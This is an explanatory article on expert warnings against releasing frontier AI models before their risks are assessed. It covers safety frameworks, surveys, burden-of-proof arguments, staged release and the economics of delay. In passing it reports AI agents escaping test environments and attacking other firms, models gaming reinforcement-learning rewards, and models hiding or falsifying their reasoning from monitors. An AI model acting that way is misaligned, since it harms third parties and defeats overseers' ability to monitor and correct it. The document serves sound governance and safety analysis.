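# Expert warnings against deploying AI systems before their risks are assessed

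## Who is warning, and how a model reaches the public

Since 2023, many of the people who build or study advanced artificial intelligence have warned that companies deploy new systems faster than anyone can assess their risks. The warnings are about frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability yet reached. Only a few companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Several of these companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

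Some of the people giving warnings want developers to complete a risk assessment before deploying a model, judging what harm it could cause, how likely that harm is, and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Others think that capability is growing too fast and that checking models one by one before release won't fix that. Opponents of both views argue that developers and society learn what a model does mainly by using it, which favours releasing early. Deployment covers any real use of a model, including use by the developer's own staff, and much of the disagreement depends on counting this internal use.

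### From training to release

A frontier model starts with pretraining, in which it learns patterns from an enormous body of text and other data. The company's leaders and research heads decide whether to begin the run, how much computing power to spend on it, and how well to protect the result from theft. Outsiders usually hear about it afterwards. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) found no public information on risk assessments before training, although most of the experts they surveyed favoured them. Safety sometimes changes decisions this early. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026), for the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that pretraining of a recent model had been delayed to allow for more security.

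Further training turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions and carries out tasks. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and some results score higher than others. Research teams choose which results to reward and which tools the model may use during training. The choice of rewards matters for safety because, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) explains, a model can score well without behaving as the researchers intended.

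Internal deployment begins when the developer's own staff start using the model for real work, often while testing is still going on. It can be extensive. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reports that Anthropic's Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026. The company alone decides which employees get access and how much freedom the model has.

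Evaluation means testing what the model can do and how it behaves. The developer's teams do most of it, sometimes with outside help. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, for example, OpenAI commissioned the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to look for risky behaviour such as persuasion and long-horizon planning. Developers usually publish a summary of the results in a document called a system card. Testing carries its own risks because a capable model may have to act to show what it can do. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* recounts how hundreds of OpenAI agents (models that take actions on a computer) broke out of their testing environment and attacked another AI firm.

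The results inform a decision under the company's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A framework typically names capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation, the chief executive or someone he designated made the decision, and a committee of the board could review it. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 left the decision to its chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Under both policies, the people with the final say on safety were also responsible for the company's commercial success. A spokesperson told Mills that OpenAI has more recently adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

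A developer that decides to release a model must also choose how widely to release it. A restricted release gives the model, or some of its abilities, only to selected users. A general release opens it to the public or to any paying customer. A staged release widens access in steps, with a review before each one. According to Exame, OpenAI offered its GPT-6.2 models for professional use and for integration into other products on 17 November 2026, and six days later began to bring a conversational version of one of them to ChatGPT. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose files people have already downloaded.

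So "before deployment" is ambiguous, because risk assessment could be required at several points. A company that tests thoroughly before public release may already have relied on the model internally for months. In 2023, the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed gave only moderate support to treating internal deployment like external deployment, with an average of 1.0 on a scale from -2 to 2, compared with 1.9 for risk assessment before deployment in general. By November 2026, Anthropic's spokesperson was telling Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

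### What an assessment contains, and when it is adequate

A test score is only one part of a risk assessment. Suppose a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The assessors first describe a possible harm, such as a criminal of modest skill using the model to shut down a hospital's network. They then evaluate the model's capability, perhaps by having it attack practice networks and counting how often it gets in. Next, in an exercise called red teaming, specialists pose as the criminal and try to get past the safeguards, which include the model's refusals, the filters on its answers and the monitoring of accounts. Finally, someone has to judge how much risk remains, given what the model can do, how well the safeguards held and how many people are likely to try such an attack.

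That last judgement doesn't follow from the measurements alone. Two assessors could accept every measurement and still disagree on whether to release the model, because one expects more determined attackers or tolerates less risk of disaster. Harm may also come from the model's own conduct, as when an agent takes steps its user never authorised. The assessors then have to ask whether the developer could notice and intervene in time.

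Calling an assessment adequate can mean at least three things. The weakest is that the developer has finished the tests it planned, which is easy to verify but can be true even if the results were terrible or the tests were badly chosen. A stronger meaning is that the remaining risk is below a threshold the developer stated beforehand. How much this assures depends on where the threshold is and who set it. The third is that an independent party has reviewed the evidence and agrees.

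Academics applied different standards when they reacted to OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science in London, said that OpenAI was right to withhold a model that had missed its safety threshold, and compared it to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, also welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight, arguing that such choices shouldn't depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield went further and asked for enforceable limits set by governments.

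Conversely, an outside evaluator might confirm that a model falls below the company's threshold but think the threshold much too lenient. So when a developer or a critic says that a model was or wasn't "adequately" tested, it's worth asking which meaning they intend.

### The main collective warnings

- March 2023, the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
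- May 2023, the extinction statement. A single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. NDTV lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind among those who signed.
- June 2024, the "right to warn" letter. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk, in public if necessary, without retaliation.
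- October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human experts, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support for building it.
- July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Employees of frontier AI companies, 1,171 of them in one count, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately slowing automated AI development.
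- 24 November 2026, the Axios report. Mills cited more than two dozen sources, according to whom many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models.

Only the last of these is directly about release, and it is a piece of journalism based on unnamed sources. The pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence are about what companies build, and the "right to warn" letter is about who may speak. Explicit demands about deployment come from individuals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that it is "not acceptable to deploy dangerous models" that people could turn against others or that could evade human control, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

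Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so some leaders of AI companies share the concerns of scientists outside the companies. Even so, Mills heard from employees who fear that executives will choose profit over safety.

### How widely researchers share the concern

Signatures show that many people hold a view, but surveys are needed to estimate what share of the field holds it. The survey closest to the question of release is also the oldest. In April and May 2023, Schuett and colleagues, all at the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 92 experts on AGI safety and governance to rate 50 statements about what the leading labs should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98 per cent agreed that labs should assess risk before deployment, and nobody disagreed. Support was weaker for stricter measures. The average rating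 was 1.3 for staged deployment and 0.6 for a rule against releasing models much more capable than existing ones, which 16 per cent opposed.

The team chose people with a record in safety and governance, so the 98 per cent doesn't represent the opinion of AI researchers in general. The team also acknowledged a likely bias towards experts they already knew, and suspected that the abstract wording raised agreement. That suspicion seems right, because it is easy to endorse "risk assessment" when the statement doesn't specify what counts as passing. Surprisingly, respondents from AGI labs agreed with the list as a whole more strongly than academics did (1.54 against 1.16), though the groups were small (25 and 13 people).

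The broadest recent evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent answered, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

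The median respondent put the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the survey's respondents put the chance at 1 per cent or less and a quarter at 25 per cent or more. He takes this spread as a sign that the field agrees on nothing, which slightly overstates the disagreement, since half the respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

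Overall support for slowing down did not rise with worry. When the 2024 round asked which pace of global progress would make respondents most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a slower one, 34 per cent a faster one and 29 per cent the current speed. In the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the slower options had together drawn just under 35 per cent. Support for "much slower" rose from 5 to 9 per cent. Respondents in 2023 were also told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the worry about losing a race, yet only about a third wanted to slow down. In 2024, 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety, but it is unclear from either result whether respondents would make release wait on an assessment.

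Selection could bias these figures either way. People who already worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about its dangers, and this self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of a Harvard event on the topic gave a median answer between 40 and 60 per cent to a similar question before the event began. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says such surveys may instead over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Wording also affects the answers. The same 2024 respondents expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2042, but did not expect every occupation to be automated until 2098.

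Later surveys are smaller. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This may well be the same survey with the "stop" answers included, so I wouldn't count it as separate confirmation.

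NDTV reports that more than 270 experts, in a study from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, saw a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years without further safeguards. The match with the AI Impacts median is a coincidence, since catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, a far lower bar than extinction. The study appears to be *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 269 of the 272 participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years. The sample therefore probably underrepresents people who think the risk is negligible.

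Some researchers reject putting numbers on extinction risk at all. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that these claims are not. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a Swedish newspaper's questionnaire to 50 researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent, others called the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to estimate the risk. These doubts apply much more to extinction than to decisions about release, since someone who finds the extinction scenarios far-fetched can still want a company to check whether its agent stays out of other people's accounts.

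The surveys cover the staff of frontier companies worst, although their opinions would be the most informative. AI Impacts recruits through published papers, and its team thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from these companies, which publish less than they used to. Only nine participants in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* worked at a frontier company. Insiders' views may differ from those of other researchers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical than the lab researchers about explosive growth in AI capability. But 25 interviews are too few to estimate what percentage of frontier company staff hold a given view. The 1,171 signatures can't provide that estimate either without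 a count of the employees who saw the statement and declined to sign.

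## The case for assessing risks before release

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, argue that developers should have to show that a powerful AI system is acceptably safe before they do anything risky with it. The journal Science published the paper in May 2024. Its 25 authors include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Laid out in steps, their argument is:

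1. Companies are racing to build AI systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive work. Such systems could do harm on a very large scale, some of it irreversible.
2. Unforeseen abilities appear as developers scale up their models, and people often discover them only after deployment.
3. Current tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can't reliably show that it lacks one.
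4. Being unprepared for these risks would cost far more than preparing too early.
5. Developers know their own systems in depth, while governments may not be able to build up the expertise for reliable testing quickly.
6. Therefore, developers of frontier models should carry the burden of proving that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, and should do so before they take high-risk steps such as deployment.

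Much of the disagreement is about whether being unprepared does far more harm than preparing too early. The authors infer that it does from the scale of the possible harm, but they don't calculate the difference. Someone who thinks that a catastrophe is very unlikely, or that delay deprives people of large benefits, can accept the other points on the list and still reject the conclusion.

The argument also leaves it unclear how a developer could ever prove that a model is safe if tests can't rule out danger. The paper proposes large safety margins, so that developers stop well short of the level of ability they are worried about. Better tests would allow smaller margins. The paper also points out that safety is easier to demonstrate when a system can't do much, so the requirement would be much easier to meet for weak models than for strong ones.

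### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Governments deciding whether to demand such proof face a timing problem, because AI abilities change within months while evidence of their harms takes much longer to collect. If governments act early, they may lock in rules that don't work or that make things worse, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may be exposed to serious harm in the meantime. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this the "evidence dilemma". Their report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't rank the two risks.

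Bengio, Hinton and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the burden of regulating AI too early. Governments would adopt rules now that take effect only when AI systems reach certain levels of ability. Strict requirements would apply automatically if progress is fast and relax if it slows. Until such rules exist, companies would make "if-then" commitments, like those attached to the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. People who doubt that AI will reach those levels give up little by agreeing to this, because the strict requirements never apply if they are right. Companies would still have to test their models, since nobody can tell without testing whether a model has reached a threshold.

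Assessment before release also makes evidence available sooner. Developers know which safety problems arose during training and how a model performed in internal tests, but they keep much of this private. A company that has to make its case before launch must compile that information and, if the reviewers are outsiders, share it with them. The dilemma is also less severe for a single model than for a law, because a company that holds a model back for a month and finds nothing wrong can then release it.

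### The burden of proof

The moral argument for placing the burden on developers is that whoever exposes other people to a risk should justify it first. A developer earns money from a release, but much of the harm can fall on people who never used the model or agreed to the risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues give the example of fake intimate images, which harm victims in ways that the product's price doesn't reflect. The practical argument is that the developer has the model, the training records and the staff who built it. Outsiders can't make their own copy to check, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

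Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose testers can't tell whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The company releases the model if critics have to prove danger, but if the company has to prove safety, it holds the model back or adds safeguards until the remaining doubt is small enough. *Affirmative safety* (2024), named for this stricter rule, proposes that regulators demand positive evidence that developers understand how their systems work and can keep certain risks below acceptable levels. In 2025 several companies voluntarily did something close to this, adding safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

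The usual way to present such evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that identifies the hazards, describes the safeguards and gives evidence for its claims. These claims must be falsifiable. The aviation, medical device and defence software industries already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers start the safety case when they plan a training run, keep updating it after deployment, and commit to not deploying future generations of models until the case has passed an internal review.

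An internal review leaves the decision with the company, so it is a much weaker check than the one Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want. They would have governments set risk thresholds, employ experts and outside auditors to examine safety cases, and hold developers liable if their claims prove false. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides the work between governments and developers similarly, but concedes that safety cases may be hard to design for general-purpose models, whose abilities interact with each other and with the setting in which people use them.

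The comparison with aviation is limited. Systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical standard of reliability. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, computer scientists can't yet give robust assurances of that kind for AI, and there is no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. A safety case for a frontier model therefore relies much more on judgement than one for an aircraft. A regulator that required aviation-grade proof would in effect ban release, so supporters of assessing risks before release have to accept a lower standard and specify what it is.

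In October 2026, 463 experts from 34 countries asked for the burden of proof to be reversed for AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet Until They Are Proven Safe* reports that their open letter, whose signatories include Hinton, Bengio and Russell, called on organisations to cut such models off from outside networks by default. An international body would then standardise safer ways of giving the models access. The letter was a reaction to the attack by OpenAI's escaped agents and to similar incidents at other companies.

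Those agents were still in testing, so an assessment that began only when a product was nearly ready for customers would have come too late to stop them. This is why the letter's default applies to testing as well as deployment. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* notes that no US federal law specifically governs these models and that the Trump administration opposes binding rules that could hinder innovation. Each company in the United States therefore still largely sets its own burden of proof.

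### Releases that nobody can undo

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct a flaw, close a criminal's account or shut the model down. It gives up these powers when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a computer needs to run the model. Websites that host the files can remove them, which stops many casual misusers, but anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove the safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues add that other developers may by then have built the model and its flaws into their own products, and that the original developer can't make them install a corrected version.

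Some effects of releasing a model are permanent even if the weights stay private. If someone has learned from a model how to get past a hospital's security, they will still know how after the model is withdrawn.

By waiting, a developer keeps the option not to release a system, which it may lose once the system is out. *Pacing the Frontier* applies the same idea to the whole field when it says that society may need "the option to buy time". The value of waiting depends on how much the developer can learn in the meantime and how much harm it could still prevent after a release.

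In an invented example, a model has an 80 per cent chance of being harmless and a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. Publishing its weights brings $10 billion in benefits if it is harmless and does $30 billion of harm if it is dangerous, so publishing at once has an expected value of $2 billion. If a few months of testing would reveal which kind of model it is, the developer could publish only if it is harmless, for an expected $8 billion minus the cost of the delay. Testing first is therefore better if the delay costs less than $6 billion.

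Now suppose the developer keeps the same model on its servers and can withdraw it after $5 billion of harm. Releasing it at once has an expected value of $7 billion, and waiting adds at most $1 billion. In the first case, waiting was valuable mostly because nobody can recall the weights.

The option to wait has no value if the developer learns nothing during the delay, and it loses value as other companies catch up. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Holding back one model's weights may therefore delay the spread of an ability by only some months, though that can still be valuable if someone uses the time to prepare.

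### Harmless records and a head start for defenders

A new AI model can do things that earlier models couldn't, and its developer may not know what they are. So the absence of a catastrophe from past models is not good evidence that the next one will be safe. GPT-4 was not an autonomous system when OpenAI released it, but Bengio, Hinton and colleagues note that people quickly adapted it to browse the web, use other software, and design and carry out chemistry experiments.

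Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that basing rules on what a model can do would be more direct, but people often learn this only after training or even after deployment. Governments have therefore used the amount of training computation as a rough proxy, with 10<sup>26</sup> operations as a common threshold for extra scrutiny.

Even if every model were equally risky, a record without disasters would be limited evidence of safety. If each release carried a 5 per cent chance of disaster, a company would still have about one chance in five of getting through thirty releases without one. Such a record is still some evidence, so someone who has predicted disaster at every launch for years should lower their estimate for the next one at least a little, especially if the new model is only slightly more capable than the last.

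Late discovery is also a problem for supporters of assessment before release. If some abilities are discovered only when large numbers of people use a model, earlier testing will not find them. This is a good reason to widen access gradually and keep assessing the model after release, rather than rely on one big test beforehand.

Gradual access also lets a developer decide who gets a new ability first. A model that finds software flaws is useful to people who repair them and to people who exploit them. If everyone gets it on the same day, attackers have an advantage, because they need only one unrepaired system, while defenders have to fix the flaw and get the fix to everybody. A few weeks of exclusive access could let defenders do much of this work before attackers get the model. There was some evidence for this approach even with the models of 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite a competition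 in which an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and a Google agent called Big Sleep that reportedly foiled attempts to exploit a flaw.

The same report warns that tools meant for defence can also help attackers, and that it is unclear which side benefits more. The problem looks worse in biology than in software, because one study the report cites suggests that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Defenders against a new pathogen would need vaccines, stockpiles and screening of DNA orders, which could take years to put in place. Early access is therefore a plausible response to the cyber risk, but a few weeks of it would do little against a model that helps people design pathogens.

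### Staged release as a ladder

Staged release is a way to put these arguments into practice. Belfield wants reviews before training and before release, starting with a duty to notify the government and possibly ending with a regulator's approval. Bengio, Clare and colleagues list the levels of access a developer can grant, from a fully closed model to one that anyone can download and modify. These proposals can be combined into a sequence of stages, with isolated testing and internal use added at the start and a review before each stage.

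| Step | Who has access | What the review before this step should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The training team | Which abilities does the developer expect, and can it protect the model from theft? |
| Isolated testing | Evaluators | Will the containment hold if the model tries to get out? |
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Does the model stay within its instructions, and would monitoring catch it if it didn't? |
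| Restricted release | Selected outsiders, such as security teams and scientists | Do the safeguards withstand attacks by specialists, and who most needs early access? |
| General release on the developer's servers | The public or any paying customer | What did the selected users find, and have defenders had time to act on it? |
| Customisation | Customers who retrain the model for their own purposes | Do the safeguards survive retraining? |
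| Published weights | Anyone, permanently | Would the risk be acceptable without any safeguards? |

Each step of a staged release adds users, reduces the developer's control and produces evidence for the next review. The last step is the largest because it is the only one the developer can't reverse. Reviewers must also be able to refuse a release. Under Belfield's proposal, a regulator that finds the evidence insufficient could order more tests, safeguards or training before allowing the release.

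A model doesn't have to reach full public release. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, one idea under consideration for the most advanced systems is to offer them through business, scientific and mathematical applications without ever giving the public their full capabilities. Testing and internal use also carry risks, so these earlier stages need real reviews too.

Releasing a model in stages makes the burden of proof easier to meet. A developer may be able to show that a model is safe enough for two hundred identified security teams long before it can show the same for the general public. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* accordingly suggests that requiring positive evidence of safety could encourage developers to release in phases.

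But the early steps of a release don't reproduce the conditions of the later ones. Selected users are few and mostly well-meaning, so they may never try what a determined criminal would try in the first week. A fault that appears once in a million conversations is unlikely to show up in a trial with ten thousand. If the company has already announced a date for the general release, the reviews can easily become a formality.

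### How long is it worth waiting?

A simple calculation shows what the length of a justified delay depends on. Waiting pays as long as

p × d × L > cost of the delay

where p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, d is the chance that the assessment finds the flaw and the developer fixes it, and L is the loss that the flaw would otherwise cause. Both L and the cost of the delay include what happens to everyone, not just to the company.

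The following numbers are purely illustrative. If p is 2 per cent, d is 50 per cent and L is $100 billion, the expected gain from the assessment is 0.02 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $1 billion. If each month of delay costs $0.5 billion, the assessment is worth a delay of up to two months. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Expected gain | Longest delay that pays |
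|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | 2 months |
| p falls to 0.5% | $0.25 billion | 2 weeks |
| p rises to 10% | $5 billion | 10 months |
| d falls to 5% | $0.1 billion | 6 days |
| d rises to 90% | $1.8 billion | 3½ months |
| L falls to $10 billion | $0.1 billion | 6 days |
| L rises to $1 trillion | $10 billion | 20 months |
| Delay costs $0.1 billion a month | $1 billion | 10 months |
| Delay costs $2 billion a month | $1 billion | 2 weeks |

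Doubling p, d or L doubles the justified delay, and doubling the monthly cost halves it. Nobody knows p or L for a frontier model to within a factor of ten. Two people whose estimates of each differ tenfold could arrive at delays that differ a hundredfold. So a company can't use the formula to decide when to launch, but people can use it to find out what they disagree about.

The best testing period is shorter than the two-month break-even point, because testing usually finds the most at the beginning. If the first month gives a 40 per cent chance of finding and fixing the flaw, and the second adds another 10 percentage points, the first month gains $0.8 billion and costs $0.5 billion. The second month costs the same but gains only $0.2 billion, so the developer should stop after one month.

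The calculation also shows why a company might stop assessing risks much sooner than the public would like. Suppose it would pay only $5 billion of the $100 billion loss, through lawsuits and lost customers, but would bear the whole cost of the delay. Its expected gain is then $50 million, which justifies a three-day delay. Shifting the burden of proof, or making developers liable for more of the harm, is meant to close this gap between the company's interests and the public's.

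The argument for waiting fails in one case when an assessment has almost no chance of keeping a dangerous flaw out of the released system. The assessment then costs money and may give false comfort. The tests may be poor, which is a serious worry now that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, or the company may find the flaw and launch anyway. Better tests would not prevent such a launch, but an outside reviewer with the power to stop a release might.

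A rival may also release the same ability regardless. If there is an 80 per cent chance that a competitor's model will cause the same loss during the delay, waiting prevents only a fifth of the expected harm. In the example, the gain falls to $0.2 billion and the justified delay to 12 days. Some developers therefore judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio, Clare and colleagues caution that small additions can add up over successive releases to a large increase in total risk. Each developer could correctly say that its own contribution was minor. A rule that applied to all developers would avoid this problem, but no company can adopt one alone.

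Finally, delay may lead to deaths, for instance if a model would improve diagnosis or speed up the search for a drug. The harm from each month can then be great enough that hardly any delay is justified. But that harm depends on how many more lives the new model would save than the best model that doctors and scientists already have, which is likely to be far fewer than AI saves altogether. A restricted release can reduce the harm further by giving hospitals and laboratories access while the assessment for everyone else continues.

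### Does precaution forbid everything?

The calculation gives strange results when L is enormous. If the possible loss is human extinction, even a tiny p seems to justify waiting forever. But someone could equally argue that the model has a tiny chance of preventing extinction, for example by helping to stop a pandemic, and that withholding it would be reckless.

A general objection to precaution is that a rule against any action that might cause serious harm gives no guidance, because it forbids both releasing a model and withholding it. Criminals might misuse the model if it is released. If it is withheld, patients might die without it, or defenders might face attackers who have a similar tool. In practice, people apply the rule only to the danger they happen to be thinking about.

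The usual reply is to restrict precaution to harm that is both catastrophic and irreversible, and to weigh ordinary drawbacks against ordinary benefits in other cases. Under this narrower rule, the harms of waiting are often easier to recover from than the harms of release. If a company waits two months, it loses revenue and its customers lose two months of a better product, but both can recover, whereas a society may not recover from losing control of an AI system or from an engineered pandemic. Proposals for assessment before release usually include a similar restriction. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want to spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research from undue bureaucracy and to concentrate scrutiny on the few most powerful systems. Belfield defends computation thresholds partly because training runs below them would avoid the extra burden.

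This restricted form of precaution leaves out some of the best-documented harms of AI. Most cases of fraud, bad medical advice and fake intimate images are neither catastrophic for society nor irreversible on a large scale, so it gives no reason to delay a release because of them. It also fails to decide cases in which both options could do irreversible harm. During a severe pandemic, withholding a model that might speed up a vaccine could lead to many thousands of deaths, while releasing it could help someone make the next pathogen. A government would then have to estimate how likely and how large each loss is, even if its estimates are poor.

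## The case for slowing capability growth itself

A developer may already have used a model to help build the next one by the time the model is checked before release. Some researchers therefore want to control how fast capability grows, whether or not a release is planned. Most of them favour pacing, which means slowing that growth without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Others want companies to stop training frontier models.

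### Risks before release

OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude models broke into three companies during separate tests. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that both developers had left off protections that the public versions of their models have. Testers have good reason to do this when they want to know the worst a model can do, but it means that a model often has the fewest restraints when its developer knows least about it. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told reporters that the evaluations companies publish may not represent how they have used their models.

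The unnamed sources in the Axios report of 24 November described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI that are far more powerful than anything the public can use and that testers find difficult, if not impossible, to contain. Mills gives two technical reasons. More capable models find more ways to get high scores in reinforcement learning by cheating. Researchers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Some of the insiders think these problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

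Anonymous sources can't show how common these views are among thousands of employees, and outsiders can't examine the models to check the claims. Still, in the replies Mills reports, neither company denies that the models are hard to control. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to its new safety requirements. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it may slow down or hold back even when doing so harms its own interests.

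According to Mills, people at both companies have also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. A strict test before release could make this more likely. A company that can't show that a model is safe for the public might never release it and use it for research instead, which no outside reviewer has to approve. That would protect the public from customers who misuse the model, but not from an accident inside the company or from whatever the model helps to build.

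Some researchers expected this a year earlier. Field and colleagues invited 182 people for an interview study, and 25 agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at frontier companies. The interviewers asked whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government. The paper's abstract reports that 17 of the 25 made a looser prediction, that companies or governments would increasingly reserve advanced coding and research models for themselves.

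| Expected outcome | Reason | Interviews in which it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | A public model would help competitors | 12 |
| Internal use | Computing power is scarce and worth more for research | 10 |
| Internal use | Others could copy or misuse the model | 6 |
| Public release | Companies need revenue and investors | 10 |
| Public release | Governments would step in | 7 |
| Public release | Some companies have an open culture or depend on sales | 6 |
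| Public release | Customers know uses that the developer doesn't | 4 |
| Public release | Secrets leak anyway | 3 |

The sample wasn't random, and the team had Claude sort the participants' positions into categories, so the percentages are rough and the participants' reasons are more useful. One participant thought that $100,000 of computing power might do the work of $1 million worth of researchers, which would make selling access to the model a poor use of it. A startup founder replied to this kind of reasoning that companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and need to show growing revenue. Companies can sell a weaker version for revenue and keep the full model for their own research, which is close to what Mills's sources describe.

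### When AI speeds up AI research

The best-known statement of the danger is *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Chan, Winter and colleagues on 28 September 2026. It argues that AI systems able to do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. The co-authors include Bengio, Pachocki, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity.

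They start with the share of AI research that AI already does. By Anthropic's own measurement, AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. A company can run as many copies of a trained model as its computers allow, so automating this research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. These would build better models, which would in turn be better researchers. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and in its full form it runs without people.

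The loop speeds up only if better researchers produce improvements faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Economists measure this with the returns to research, r, usually defined as how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Dong's (董) *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report on the paper, gives central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9, based on historical data from three subfields of AI research.

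In the simplest model, AI does all the research, and the amount of research done each month is proportional to the efficiency of the software. Each doubling of efficiency then takes this many times as long as the one before:

2<sup>(1 − r)/r</sup>

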